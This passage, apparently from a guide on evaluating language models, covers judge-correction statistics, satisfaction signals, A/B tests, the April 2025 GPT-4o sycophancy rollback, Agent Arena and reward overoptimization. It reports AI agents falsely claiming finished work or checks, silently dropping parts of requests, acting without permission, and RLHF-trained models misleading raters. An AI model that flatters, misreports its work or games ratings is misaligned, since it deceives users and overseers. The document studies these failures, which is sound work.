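$$\hat p = \bar J_{5000} + (\bar H_{400} - \bar J_{400}) = 60\% + (55\% - 60\%) = 55\%$$

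where $\bar J$ is the new model's average win rate according to the judge and $\bar H$ according to people. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(J)}{5000} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(H-J)}{400}}$$

The second term is usually much larger because it rests on only 400 pairs. Its size depends on how often the judge and people disagree on individual pairs. If they disagree on 40 of the 400, with the judge choosing the new model in 30 and people choosing it in the other 10, the 95% margin is 3.3 points either way. If they disagree on 100, split 60 and 40, the margin is 5.1 points, although the average error is five points in both cases.

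The 400 human verdicts alone would also give 55%, with a margin of 4.9 points. With 100 disagreements, the full correction is therefore slightly worse than ignoring the judge. A common refinement gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative:

$$\hat p = \bar H_{400} + \lambda\,(\bar J_{5000} - \bar J_{400})$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human verdicts. The best value is about 0.75 with 40 disagreements and 0.46 with 100.

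| Disagreements in 400 pairs | People only | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±4.9 points | ±3.3 | ±3.1 |
| 100 | ±4.9 points | ±5.1 | ±4.3 |

Adding human ratings would reduce the margin more than adding judge verdicts. With 100 disagreements and the full correction, raising the number of judged pairs from 5,000 to 20,000 would reduce the margin only from 5.1 to 4.9 points, while doubling the human sample from 400 to 800 would reduce it to 3.7.

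The 400 pairs have to be drawn at random from the comparisons the evaluator cares about. A correction estimated on short factual questions may not work for long letters of advice, and a correction for one model may not work for another whose answers trigger a different bias. The method also treats the human verdicts as correct, so it can't remove errors in them.

### Simulated users

Shoaeinaeini and colleagues had a language model play the user in 9,000 conversations about booking restaurants and hotels. They gave each simulated user one of ten personality traits and had two model judges rate, from 0 to 5, how clearly the trait showed.

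Simulated users described as extraverted scored 4.9, while those described as introverted scored 1.0 and those described as closed to new experience scored 0.1. In a separate check where the users had no assigned trait, a judge classed 74% of them as emotionally stable and the rest as conscientious. A test with such users would reveal little about how a model treats someone who is anxious, impatient or reluctant to explain what they want.

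Simulated users also make it easy to mistake a smooth conversation for a successful one. About 90% of the conversations reached the scripted closing line, "Thanks a lot! That's all I need", but only 85% ended with a correct booking. When the system adapted to cues in the user's behavior, the judges predicted that users would prefer it to the ordinary version by 60% to 35%, but rated it slightly less truthful, at 4.61 out of 5 instead of 4.71. No real customers took part, so the 60% is a model's prediction of what simulated users would prefer.

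Telling the system the user's trait sometimes made its responses worse. Qwen3 and Gemini copied the hostility of users labeled disagreeable, and the judges strongly preferred the version without the label. Simulated users are good for finding failures such as copied hostility or forgotten requests, because an evaluator can run thousands of conversations and inspect the transcripts.

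## Measuring satisfaction in deployed products

A company that has deployed a model can learn from people who need the answers for their own purposes, so it doesn't have to recruit raters or guess what a stranger meant. But most users never give an opinion, so the company has to infer their satisfaction from the few who click a rating button and from what the rest write and do next. It can also randomly assign users to two versions of the model and compare the results.

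### What a product records

Each signal has a usual interpretation and several others that fit the same data:

| Signal | Usual interpretation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The answer helped | The answer flattered the user, or sounded right but was wrong |
| Thumbs down | The answer was poor | The model gave accurate but unwelcome news, or rightly refused a request |
| Rephrased request | The model misunderstood | The first answer helped the user see what to ask, or the user wants a second version to compare |
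| Thanks | The user is content | Politeness, or a way to end a conversation that is going nowhere |
| Complaint | The answer was poor | The task itself is frustrating, or the user expects a correction to work |
| Copying or downloading | The user will use the work | The user plans to repair it elsewhere or show a colleague the mistake |
| Leaving without a reply | The user gave up | The user got what they needed, or the phone rang |
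| Coming back | The product is worth using | Yesterday's answer didn't work, or an employer requires the product |

Downloads look like one of the stronger signals of satisfaction because people rarely save work they don't want, but download counts can overstate it. In one week before it launched an agent ranking in June 2026, Arena counted more than 50,000 downloads from Agent Mode, where a model uses tools to carry out whole tasks. Some people download the same project repeatedly as they revise it. Others are recovering work from sessions that have become unusable, for which Arena's help page offers a special download link.

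Long conversations are just as ambiguous a sign of satisfaction. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 378 coding conversations of two or more turns from two public collections. A language model scored users' satisfaction, which fell as conversations grew longer. Fixing bugs made up 11.5 to 15.1% of the tasks in conversations of two to four turns, but more than a quarter at five and six turns. Many users apparently continued because the code didn't work. Harder tasks also take more turns, so length alone doesn't show that the model did badly.

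Combining signals helps only if they don't share a weakness. The tenant who got the warm answer might click thumbs up, type "thank you", copy the letter and leave. All four signals look good, but the tenant produced them before learning that the deadline was wrong.

### When 1% of users click

In this invented example, 100,000 people each have one conversation, and 80% are satisfied. Satisfied users click a rating button 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 3% of the time, so 1% of all users click. The company then tries one change that makes the answers better and another that makes them warmer. The warmer answers don't satisfy any additional users, but they make satisfied users twice as likely to click.

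| Version | Users satisfied | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Positive share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Better answers | 85% | 425 | 450 | 49% |
| Warmer answers | 80% | 800 | 600 | 57% |

The 40% measured for the original is half the true rate, and the change that satisfied no additional users looks like the bigger improvement. The usual margin of error on the 40% is only about three points either way, because it accounts for random variation in the sample of clicks but not for differences between users who click and those who don't.

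Real thumbs data have this problem too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that in a set of ratings of Anthropic's Claude, 75.7% were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, with 42,857 ratings in each month. If the ratings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper warns against comparing these rates directly with rates for general traffic, because people who click are self-selected and may rate unusual conversations. It treats trends within the ratings as informative, which is reasonable as long as who clicks and why stay about the same.

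Comparisons between tasks can go wrong in the same way. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, points out that users who do some tasks may be more critical than those who do others. The study therefore also used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the AI had completed each task, counting partial completion as failure. This covers conversations that nobody rated, but it replaces the user's opinion with a model's judgment of the transcript.

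A company that wants an absolute satisfaction rate should survey a random sample of users. If it asks 2,000 people and 78% of the 1,200 who answer are satisfied, the true share among the 2,000 lies between 47% (if every non-respondent was unhappy) and 87% (if every one was happy). The same reasoning gives an even wider range, from 0.4% to 99.4%, for the buttons in the original version.

### Classifiers that infer satisfaction from the conversation

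A satisfaction classifier assigns a label or score to every conversation, whether or not the user clicked anything. The evaluator defines the labels, then either prompts a language model to apply them or trains a smaller statistical model on examples.

Labels for satisfaction need careful definitions. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives rules for judging whether an answer satisfied a software developer, based on the developer's next prompt. "No, that's wrong" counts as unsatisfied, as does a pointed question such as why the model used an outdated library. A prompt that shows progress on the task counts as satisfied. If the developer changes the subject or pastes in a new error message without comment, the label is "cannot judge", so that the classifier doesn't count a lack of feedback as approval. Another rule treats an apology in the model's next reply as a sign that the developer was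 unhappy. This could distort comparisons between models, because a model that apologizes at the slightest pushback would seem to have unhappier users.

Some definitions mix satisfaction with task success. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) defines a dialogue as satisfactory when the system resolves the user's queries and achieves the user's goals. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) prompts a model judge to consider whether the coding agent solved the problem, whether the user expressed thanks or frustration, and how the conversation ended. For the contented tenant with the wrong deadline, these cues conflict, so the score depends on which one the judge weighs more.

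A judge that sees only the conversation also has to predict how an average user would react. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids the judge to use any user profile, so the judge can't allow for differences in taste. The prompt's scale runs from 1 to 5, with 3 just on the dissatisfied side. A company that counted 3 as satisfied would report a higher satisfaction rate from the same scores.

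A method called SPUR has a language model write a rubric from example conversations and then uses the rubric to score new ones. The rubric can capture how a product's users express approval, but it may not suit other users. When Zhang and colleagues tried SPUR on coding conversations, its scores were biased.

The best check is to compare the classifier's labels with users' own ratings on conversations that weren't used to build it. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* uses five-fold cross-validation for its trained models. The researchers split the data into five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every conversation has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. As with any test set, each user's conversations should all be in the same part.

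Many checks on satisfaction scores rely on other readers instead of the users. Zhang and colleagues report that manual reviews matched a language model's satisfaction scores in more than 87% of cases. They then had student annotators give 112 conversations overall scores, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o tended to score the same conversations higher. The annotators were also inferring how a stranger felt, and they agreed with one another only a little over 70% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that such scores can miss users who simply left.

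Even a fairly good classifier can misstate a change. Suppose it catches 60% of dissatisfied conversations and wrongly flags 10% of satisfied ones. If $d$ is the true share of dissatisfied conversations, the share it flags is

$$f = 0.6\,d + 0.1\,(1-d) = 0.1 + 0.5\,d$$

When users are dissatisfied in 20% of conversations, the classifier also flags 20%, although two in five of its flags are wrong. If a better model then cuts the true share to 10%, the classifier flags 15%, so the company sees only half of the improvement. Solving the equation for $d$ corrects the figure, provided that the error rates stay the same. A new model can change those rates, for instance if its friendly manner leads unhappy users to complain more politely. The company therefore has to check the classifier again on the new model's conversations.

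### A/B tests from assignment to decision

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to the current model and others to a candidate. It should assign models by user rather than by message, and keep each user in the same group throughout the test. Otherwise a user could get both models in one conversation, and the company couldn't tell which one had caused a later complaint or return visit.

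Before the test starts, the company chooses a main measure, the smallest gain worth having, the length of the test and any harms that would block a launch. Suppose it plans to ask users whether they got what they needed, and 62% now say yes. To detect a change of $\delta$ with 80% power, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

answers, or roughly 37,000 for a one-point change. If 50,000 people in each group answer, and 63% say yes with the candidate, the estimated gain is 1.0 point with a margin of 0.6 either way. The company then checks the harms it listed in advance and decides whether so small a gain justifies the change.

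It should also check the size of the groups. If an even split of 100,000 users produces records for 51,000 people in one group and 49,000 in the other, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. One version may be crashing before it records anything, in which case the users remaining in the two groups are no longer comparable.

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but it doesn't make the users who click representative of all users. In the earlier example, an A/B test would correctly show that the warmer version raised the positive share of clicks from 40% to 57%. The only mistake would be to conclude that more people were satisfied.

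Novelty can produce a real but temporary difference. People may use a new model more because they are curious about it, or rate it lower because they are used to the old one. If its lead is three points in users' first week and half a point in their fourth, the average over the month understates the initial lead and overstates the lasting one. The company should compare the groups by time since each user first saw the new model. New customers are a useful check because they never used the old model.

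A short test can also end before the consequences are known. A week is long enough to find out whether tenants like a letter, but not whether they recover their deposits. Stopping as soon as the result becomes significant creates a different error, because a company that checks every day has many chances to mistake random variation for a gain.

More use isn't always better, either. Suppose that each week a typical user of the old model finishes ten tasks with two messages each, and a typical user of the new one finishes nine with three messages each. Messages rise from 20 to 27, or 35%, while finished tasks fall by 10%. The worse model would look better on a dashboard of messages or minutes. Similarly, Arena found that some models with low listed prices were expensive in practice, partly because users needed more turns before they were satisfied. Companies should measure finished tasks, and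 treat messages and minutes as the effort and time they take.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these methods in place when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered and agreed with people too much. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, three days later.

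The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in training. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs data probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from it.

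Before launch, the evidence pointed in different directions:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of ability, chat and personality | Generally good | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | They worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |

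The numbers were favorable, but the testers were uneasy about the update. OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because training had just started to reward thumbs ratings, which OpenAI's tests measure. The tests also measure choices between two answers and patterns of use.

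A small test is also bad at finding rare harm. OpenAI's fuller account describes a model that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. If one conversation in 10,000 went seriously wrong, a test of 5,000 conversations would have a 61% chance of containing no such case. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, so even one conversation each would have produced 50,000 cases a week, which would still be too small a share to change an average rating much.

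The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the second, it changed its launch rules so that behavioral problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can block a release, as safety risks already could. It committed to stopping a launch on the basis of testers' judgments or indirect measurements even when an A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests before launch, let volunteers try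 some models early, and publish known limitations with smaller updates.

These rules address the mistake made in April, when the favorable A/B result decided the launch. But they don't specify how serious testers' doubts must be, or how many testers must share them, to outweigh a good result. Testers probably say "slightly off" about many models that turn out to be fine. A company that wants to give such remarks more weight could ask testers to describe the fault, then build a quick test for it before launch.

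### Agent Arena

Most A/B tests are private, but Arena has run a similar public experiment since June 2026. In Agent Mode, a user assigns a task, such as building a website or researching a market, and Arena picks a model at random to do it. The user works with one model without seeing its name, and doesn't vote between two answers as in Arena's blind battles. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, followed by research at 10.8% and planning at 10.6%.

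For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with the average model. In words, it takes the average outcome of the sessions that used the model and subtracts the average outcome of all sessions, after weighting the sessions as if every model had received an equal share. Arena writes this, for model $t$, as

$$\hat\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i} - \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad\text{with}\qquad w_i = \frac{q(T_i)}{p_i(T_i)}$$

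Here $T_i$ is the model in session $i$, and $Y_i$ is the outcome, such as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The term $p_i(T_i)$ is the probability that Arena would choose that model for that session, and $q(T_i)$ is the probability if all models had equal shares. The full version gives recent sessions more weight and can also estimate the effects of tools and system prompts, but at launch Arena varied only the main model.

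An invented case with three models shows why the weights matter:

| Model | Share of sessions | Weight | Success rate | Effect without weights | Effect with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.67 | 70% | +7.5 points | +10 points |
| B | 25% | 1.33 | 60% | −2.5 points | 0 points |
| C | 25% | 1.33 | 50% | −12.5 points | −10 points |

Without weights, A's many sessions raise the average it is compared with to 62.5%. Weighting lowers that average to 60%. If a fourth model joins with a success rate of 80%, the average rises to 65% and A's effect falls to +5, although A's performance hasn't changed. A falling score in Agent Arena therefore doesn't mean that users have become less satisfied with the model.

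In June, GPT-5.5 at its high setting led the ranking at 10.7% above average, and Grok 4.3 came last at 25.1% below. The score was an average of five signals. By the revision of 18 November 2026 there were four, with equal weights:

| Signal in June | Signal in November | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Task completion | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task |
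| Praise or complaint | Praise or complaint | What the user writes about the work |
| Steerability | Steerability | Whether the user accepts or rejects what the model does, especially after a correction |
| Recovery from command errors | Bash reliability | The record of commands that the model ran |
| Calls to tools that don't exist | Not in the index | The record of tool calls |

Only the signals in the last two rows don't depend on the user's impression. They made up two of the score's five signals in June but only one of its four in November, so the share of the score that depends on users' impressions has risen from 60% to 75%.

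Arena also changed two definitions in the autumn, for reasons that apply to other products. Steerability had measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got the work right the first time received no credit. Since 30 September, Arena has scored every turn that it can judge. The command-line signal had a similar flaw because it covered only sessions in which something went wrong. It also counted any later command that worked as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failure. Since 12 October, a language model has judged whether each command failed through the agent's fault, and the score counts failures per command.

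Random assignment gives Agent Arena a large advantage over ordinary product data, because a model can't score well just by attracting easier tasks or more cheerful users. But users still choose whether to click "approve", and a model's manner may affect that choice, as the warmer answers did in the example above. Arena also switches models during a session if a response is likely to fail. Crediting the whole session to the original model would then reward it for another model's work, but leaving the session out would hide a failure.

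The separate signals can lead to different choices. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, based on 1,064,228 sessions, the three leading models were all Anthropic's, at their maximum settings:

| Model | Index | Task completion | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
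| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 | Not given |

Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but on task completion it is only 4 points ahead of Opus 5.5 and 8 behind Sonnet 5.5, so its lead must come mainly from the other signals. A company that only wants users to confirm that the job is done may see little reason to pay four times as much and wait more than twice as long.

An "approve" click also depends on what the user has checked. Arena found in June that when a request had several parts, agents left one out without saying so 8% of the time. A user who doesn't notice the missing part may approve and even praise the work. In October, Arena started a separate Alignment Index, which measures how often agents claim to have finished work they haven't, act without permission, or attribute statements to users who never made them. In the first 90,000 sessions, Arena found that even leading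 models sometimes claimed to have run checks they hadn't run. None of these failures counts toward the main agent score, so a buyer has to look up both rankings.

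## When raters are satisfied but the task has failed

To learn how often satisfied users have overlooked a failure, an evaluator needs conversations with both a satisfaction rating and a separate check of the result. Customer service conversations are convenient for this because a program can check whether the agent changed the order or booked the flight.

### A pleasant conversation and an unchanged order

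Companies often choose between versions of a customer-service agent without asking customers. A language model plays the customer, a model judge scores the transcripts, and the company releases the version with the higher score. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tests how well this works on retail and airline tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench. Each task has a required result, such as a particular change to an order, and a mostly automatic check determines whether the agent achieved it.

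The three Amazon researchers ran 25 agent configurations from six developers and collected 3,691 conversations with a verified result. Two kinds of model judge scored each conversation from 1 to 7. A policy-aware judge read everything, including the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and assessed whether the agent had followed the rules and solved the problem. A satisfaction judge read only the messages visible to the customer and rated how the conversation felt.

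Three people also rated 150 conversations from the visible messages, without knowing which agent they were reading or whether it had succeeded. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". They were satisfied (5 or higher) with 40 conversations. The task had failed in 23 of those (57.5%), compared with 57.3% of all 150, so the ratings did not indicate whether the task had succeeded.

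| Who judged | Failure rate when the judge was satisfied | Failure rate overall | Chance that a success outscores a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 57.5% | 57.3% | 44% |
| Satisfaction judge | 32.7% | 40.2% | 49% |
| Policy-aware judge | 20.0% | 40.2% | 73% |

A useless rating would score 50% in the last column. The policy-aware judge did better, probably because it had access to the agent's actions, though it was also given a different question.

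In one conversation, a customer asked to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-neck shirt. The agent reported that it had made both changes, but it had left one order unchanged. The customer left content, the panel gave the conversation 5.5, and both model judges gave it 7. The example shows that the check is strict, since 12 of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct, and that a judge with the full record can miss a single omission.

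The 57.5% comes from only 40 conversations, so its margin of error is about 15 points either way. The full set of 150 gives firmer evidence. Satisfaction ratings there had a correlation of −0.15 with success, which makes a strong positive link in this set unlikely. The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, and none of these predicted success either. The five ratings mostly rose and fell together, so they may all have measured whether the conversation felt good.

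However, the 57.5% shouldn't be read as the failure rate of ordinary agents, because the panel's conversations appear to come from a separate set that the researchers made with 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of them deliberately impaired. One was limited to six steps and completed no tasks. People still rated it 4.6 on average, higher than any of the three best versions, because its conversations stopped while it still seemed to be helping. Agents like this one add failures without lowering the ratings much, which makes the set a hard test. The customers were also simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the result on live ones.

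The study found a similar problem in conversations with a math tutor. People rated 31 of them at least 8 out of 10, but 12 of those had reached a wrong answer. In one, the task was to count the passes made when 11 players each pass to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out 30 passes per player but gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and still got 10 out of 10. Bodhwani and colleagues compare the failure rate, about 39%, with a 20% limit they chose themselves. This shows that satisfaction is a poor guarantee of success, but not that it is uninformative. Showing that would require a comparison with the failure rate of all the tutoring conversations.

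### Studies in which satisfied users had mostly succeeded

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, found a much closer link. They had 776 people each talk with one of seven voice assistants for ten minutes. In 284 of the conversations, the user had a checkable task, such as booking a flight or arranging a meeting, and software counted the completed steps. The correlation between task progress and satisfaction was 0.87.

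That figure compares the averages of seven models, so it doesn't show how often a satisfied user's task had failed. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.3 to 0.98. In three of the 21 pairs of models, users were more satisfied with the model that made less progress. In the most striking case, GPT-4o mini's audio version completed 55.7% of the steps and Qwen3-Omni 36.6%, yet users were slightly more satisfied with Qwen3-Omni (3.73 out of 6, against 3.52). The difference in satisfaction is within the margin of error, but the GPT model clearly wasn't rated higher, despite completing nearly 20 percentage points more of the steps. Its voice may be one reason, because 31% of the people who complained about the model said that the voice or language changed.

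In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users gave a computer task to two unnamed agents, which worked on identical virtual machines. Users watched recordings of both, marked each as correct or not, and picked the one they preferred. The researchers conclude from 2,201 votes on 12 agents that correctness is the main influence on preference. The agents' published scores and correctness rates correlate at about 0.98. When both agents were correct, users did not consistently prefer the faster one or the one that took fewer steps.

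Users didn't always prefer the agent that was correct more often. Claude Sonnet 4 led in user preference with 1,167 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1,140, but slightly less of its work was marked correct (52.0% versus 52.3%). Users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it had understood the request, made some progress or tried to fix its mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many.

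The main weakness of this evidence is that the same person judged correctness and chose the winner. Someone who liked an agent may have been more willing to call its work correct. Other annotators labeled 100 of the recordings independently and agreed fairly well about correctness (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa, was 0.78), so the labels didn't just reflect personal preference. But all the annotators could have missed a mistake that is hard to see in a recording.

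The three studies probably differ so much because their raters could see different things. GAUGE's panel saw only what the agent had said, while Wang and colleagues' users watched the agents work. In the voice study, an on-screen display tracked the completed steps and participants earned an extra dollar for finishing the task, so they had both the means and a reason to notice a failure. Most chat products are closer to GAUGE's set-up, since users like the tenant with the wrong deadline see nothing on the screen that reveals the error.

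### How a rating can rank models and still miss failures

In GAUGE, the satisfaction judge did no better than chance at telling a successful conversation from a failed one. But when two agents' success rates were at least 10 points apart, its average scores ranked them correctly about 90% of the time.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Three models each have the same number of conversations:

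| Model | Users satisfied | Failures among satisfied users | Failures among dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Ranking the three models by user satisfaction gives the same order as ranking them by task success. Within each model, though, satisfied users are as likely as dissatisfied users to have a failed task. Across all three models, 33.6% of satisfied users' tasks failed, compared with 35% of all users' tasks. This could easily happen in practice, because a developer that makes a model more capable often makes it more pleasant too. The satisfaction ranking would then stay correct only as long as capability and pleasantness kept improving together.

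Averaging also removes a lot of noise. In the voice study, differences between the seven models account for only about 13% of the variation in individual satisfaction ratings, and the rest comes from the user, the task and chance. A single rating typically differed from its model's average by about 1.4 points, but an average of 111 ratings has a standard error of only 0.13. The models' averages ranged from 3.3 to 5.0, so their ranking is fairly clear.

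Some of that noise comes from the user's temperament. In GAUGE, agents succeeded at 38% of tasks whether the simulated customers were anxious or skeptical, but the two groups' satisfaction scores differed by 1.2 points out of 7. A company's satisfaction rate could therefore change because its mix of customers changed, even if its agent worked exactly as before.

The policy-aware judge ranked agents better still. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the ranking of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their success rates. The judge ranked the worse agent higher in only 0.9% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 points, but in 27 of the 87 closer pairs (31%). The confidence interval for that 31% runs from 12% to 50%, so its upper end is at chance level.

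The judge may not be the only source of these errors. Each agent's success rate has a standard error of three points or more, so a measured five-point gap between two agents could be due to chance. Averaging four judges left 27 errors. When the judge could skip pairs with very similar scores, its error rate fell to 14.8%, but it ranked fewer than half of the close pairs. Developers need the most help with close pairs, because successive versions of a good agent rarely differ by 10 points.

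### How training widens the gap

RLHF rewards a model for high predicted ratings, so it also rewards anything that raises ratings without improving the result. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, measured part of this effect. Collecting human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized answers against the smaller models, and tracked how the large model's score changed.

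One way to optimize is best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The distance from the original model is $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The true score then followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it turns down. As an invented example, let $\alpha$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.3, and suppose the small reward model's own score rises by 1.2 per unit of distance:

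| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Reward model's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.16 |

The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which here means choosing from about 43 answers. With 60,000 answers, the reward model's score is the highest yet, but nearly all the gain in true score is gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

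For reinforcement learning, the curve was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

It has the same general shape, with a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further for the same gain, so a distance that is safe with one method isn't necessarily safe with the other.

Two effects probably produce these curves. If a score is true quality plus unrelated noise, choosing the highest score selects partly for noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any rise in the score is real. This makes the gains smaller than they look, but it can't turn them into losses. The downturn must have another cause, most likely answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

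Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helped in these tests only by stopping the training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports the general pattern, finding that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix the problem in those methods and may have made it worse.

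Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to measure how much the number of comparisons matters. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. The best true score that optimization could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that quantity by only 40%, and doubling 300,000 adds less than 3%. In their theory, the squared distance $d^2$ at which to stop grows with $\ln M$, so a developer with ten times as much data can train only a little longer before quality falls. A curve in $\ln M$ fitted nearly as well in most tests, but returns diminish quickly on either curve.

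All three studies used a model in place of people. Labelers' ratings of OpenAI's Reddit summaries also rose and then fell as training continued, which is some human evidence for the downturn. But even a perfect reward model would predict only what people prefer, including answers whose errors they can't see.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training models with a standard RLHF method made them better at convincing people their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer to difficult reading questions (QuALITY) or programming problems (APPS). After RLHF, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS.

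Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 60% of answers overall. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that people accept 60% of them, approval rises to 70% even though the model gives no more right answers than before.

Nobody had set out to train these models to mislead. A technique that can detect deliberately planted deception didn't work on them, so developers can't count on it to catch the problem. With a longer time limit, people would presumably accept fewer wrong answers. But ordinary users often spend less than ten minutes on an answer, and Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more errors when the writing sounds authoritative.

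The models in this experiment are now old, and RLHF is now often combined with training on checkable problems, which rewards right answers directly. In GAUGE, people were still satisfied with many failed conversations with agents built on a 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GAUGE doesn't compare the same model before and after RLHF, so it can't show that preference training made those failures harder to see.

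### Choosing between two candidates

Suppose a company runs an assistant that helps tenants file claims, and has to decide which of two new versions to release. It has raters compare each version with the current model, and has lawyers check 4,000 completed tasks from each. All the figures are invented:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the current model | 64% | 54% |
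| Verified task success | 78% | 86% |
| Tasks with a serious error | 4.0% | 1.5% |

One way to decide is with a weighted average. If the win rate counts for 50%, task success for 30% and freedom from serious errors for 20%, the scores are

$$\text{A} = 0.5 \times 64 + 0.3 \times 78 + 0.2 \times 96 = 74.6$$

$$\text{B} = 0.5 \times 54 + 0.3 \times 86 + 0.2 \times 98.5 = 72.5$$

A wins, even though in 10,000 conversations it would make 250 more serious errors than B and fail 800 more tasks. The difference in serious errors changes the result by only half a point because both candidates avoid such errors most of the time. If errors keep their 20% weight, A wins whenever the win rate has a weight above about 38%, and there is no obvious way to decide whether that is too much. Arena's optional factuality ranking allows the same kind of trade-off between popularity and accuracy.

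The company could instead set a minimum standard and compare win rates only among the candidates that meet it. The current model succeeds in 81% of tasks and makes a serious error in 2%, so a sensible rule would require a new version to do at least as well on both measures. A fails on both, which leaves only B.

Someone still has to pick the standard, and that choice can decide the outcome, just as the choice of weights did. If the company required only 75% success and allowed errors in 5% of tasks, both candidates would pass, and A would win on preference. But lawyers and managers can more easily agree on how many missed deadlines are tolerable than on how many points of win rate a missed deadline is worth. They should set the standard before they see the results. If neither candidate passes, the company keeps the current model.

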